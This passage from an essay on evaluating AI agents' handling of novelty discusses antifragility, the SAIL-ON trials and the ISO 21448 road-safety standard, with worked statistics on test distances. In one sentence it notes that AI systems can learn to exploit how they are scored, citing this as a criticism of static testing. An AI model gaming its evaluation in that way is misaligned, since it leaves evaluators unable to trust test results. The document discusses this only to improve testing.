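In the worked example of NRP, the robust agent outscored the adapting one but learned nothing from the novelty. If the next novelty breaks the strategy that protected the robust agent, it has no way to recover, whereas an agent that improves with each novelty may be better prepared.

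SAIL-ON's resets make it impossible to measure antifragility. A test would expose one agent to, say, five different novelties without a reset and compare its response to each with that of a fresh copy. Suppose a fresh copy needs 40 instances on average to recover from any of them. If the experienced agent needs 40 on its first novelty and 20 on its fifth, it has become better at adapting, but if it needs 60 on its fifth, its earlier adaptations have harmed it. Evaluators would have to vary the order of the novelties, because an easy one at the end could look like improvement.

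*Preparing for Black Swans* (2024) suggests that systems should seek out controlled stress, much as vaccination trains the immune system and deliberate burning protects some ecosystems. It also emphasizes decisions in which the size of a mistake matters, which the usual averages miss. In *Position*, Jin and Lee (2025) call for an antifragile approach to AI safety as a complement to existing work on robustness. They criticize static testing partly because a fixed test covers too few scenarios and because systems can learn to exploit the way they are scored.

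The immune system is a less reassuring example because a measles vaccine gives little protection against unrelated diseases. Similarly, an agent that gets better at handling new rents may be no better prepared for new dice. Whether practice on known novelties helps with unknown ones depends on how well the known ones represent the rest, and this sampling problem limits every other score too.

Antifragility also makes certification harder. Test results apply to the agent as it was when tested, but an antifragile agent changes itself whenever something surprises it. After five novelties, it may perform better on average but have a new fault that no evaluator has seen. Evaluators would have to certify the way it learns or test it again after each substantial change.

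### How a car-safety standard treats the unknown

Car makers face a similar problem, because no list of road situations is complete. ISO 21448, a standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a driver-assistance or automated-driving system works as specified but the specification or the technology is inadequate. It sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the scenarios lead to hazardous behaviour. The aim is to shrink the set of unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable.

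According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers must evaluate known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. The SOTIF standard doesn't provide a way to measure how large the set of unknown scenarios is. Instead, it suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, according to the literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023).

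Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, set out the statistical argument for automatic emergency braking. The danger is that the system brakes for no reason and another car hits the braking car from behind.

1. The developers choose a benchmark, such as how often human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If drivers in a country cover 600 billion km a year and have 200,000 such collisions, that is one per 3 million km.
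2. They set an acceptable rate of harm, $A_H$, at or below that benchmark.
3. They calculate how far test cars must drive without a single case of unintended braking. If $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of passing a system that is too dangerous, the distance is

$$\tau = \frac{-\ln \alpha}{A_H}$$

With $\alpha$ at 5%, the distance is three times 3 million km, or about 9 million km. The same formula gave 30,000 as the number of unchanged instances needed to show a low false-alarm rate.

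4. If unintended braking occurs before the cars have covered the distance, the test has failed. Depending on how serious the event could have been, the developers must modify the system and start a new test. They may not just drive further until the average looks acceptable, because that would raise the chance of passing a dangerous system.

Developers can shorten the distance by taking into account that most unintended braking hurts nobody. Suppose a car is close behind in one case out of ten, and its driver can't avoid a collision in half of those. If every such collision counts as harm, the acceptable rate of unintended braking is 20 times the acceptable rate of harm, and 450,000 km is enough.

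The rate of harm from novelties is how often they occur, multiplied by the share the agent mishandles, multiplied by the chance that mishandling one causes harm. SAIL-ON's trials estimate only the share mishandled. Suppose a novelty occurs once in 10,000 instances, every mishandled one causes harm, and users accept one harmful event per million instances. The agent may then mishandle at most 1% of novelties. Showing with 95% confidence that it meets this limit would take 299 randomly drawn novelties without a failure.

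Road tests have a great advantage over trials with chosen novelties because nobody has to list the unknown scenarios. Cars on ordinary roads meet them at their natural frequency. But some scenarios are so rare that the tests take a very long time. Showing that a car meets a standard of one fatal crash per 300 million km would require about 900 million km without one. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, regard direct proof by mileage as infeasible for automated driving. Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways to shorten road tests and found that all had substantial gaps and none could fully replace the tests.

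ISO 21448 is also less rigorous than its formula suggests. Putze and colleagues found that the clauses they examined don't require developers to quantify risk, and that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", a term its other definitions depend on. They also object to treating the factors in the calculation as independent of the system, since a car that chooses motorways more often will meet more trucks. In games, too, how often a novelty matters depends partly on the agent. For example, a change in railway rents will hardly affect a Monopoly agent that never buys railways.

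Lehman and colleagues' concern about a future that is unknown in kind also applies to road tests. The standard's formula assumes that the rate of hazardous events stays constant, and developers must argue that their test routes cover the relevant scenarios, including unknown ones. If a fleet finished its test drives before electric scooters became common, its clean record would be little evidence of how its vehicles handle scooters.

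Two of the standard's requirements would still improve novelty testing. One, as Putze and colleagues report, is that developers must show both that the overall risk is low and that no known scenario could lead to an unreasonable risk for particular road users. In novelty testing, an agent's good average could then not make up for a known failure that endangers someone, and its developers would have to fix the failure or keep the agent out of situations where it could occur.

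The other requirement is to keep monitoring the system after release and to check whether the original risk estimate was accurate. Operators of deployed agents could record each change that an agent was not prepared for, when it began, when the agent detected it and what losses it caused. Over time, these records would give evaluators a measured frequency of novelty and a collection of real changes to sample at random, neither of which SAIL-ON's evaluators had.
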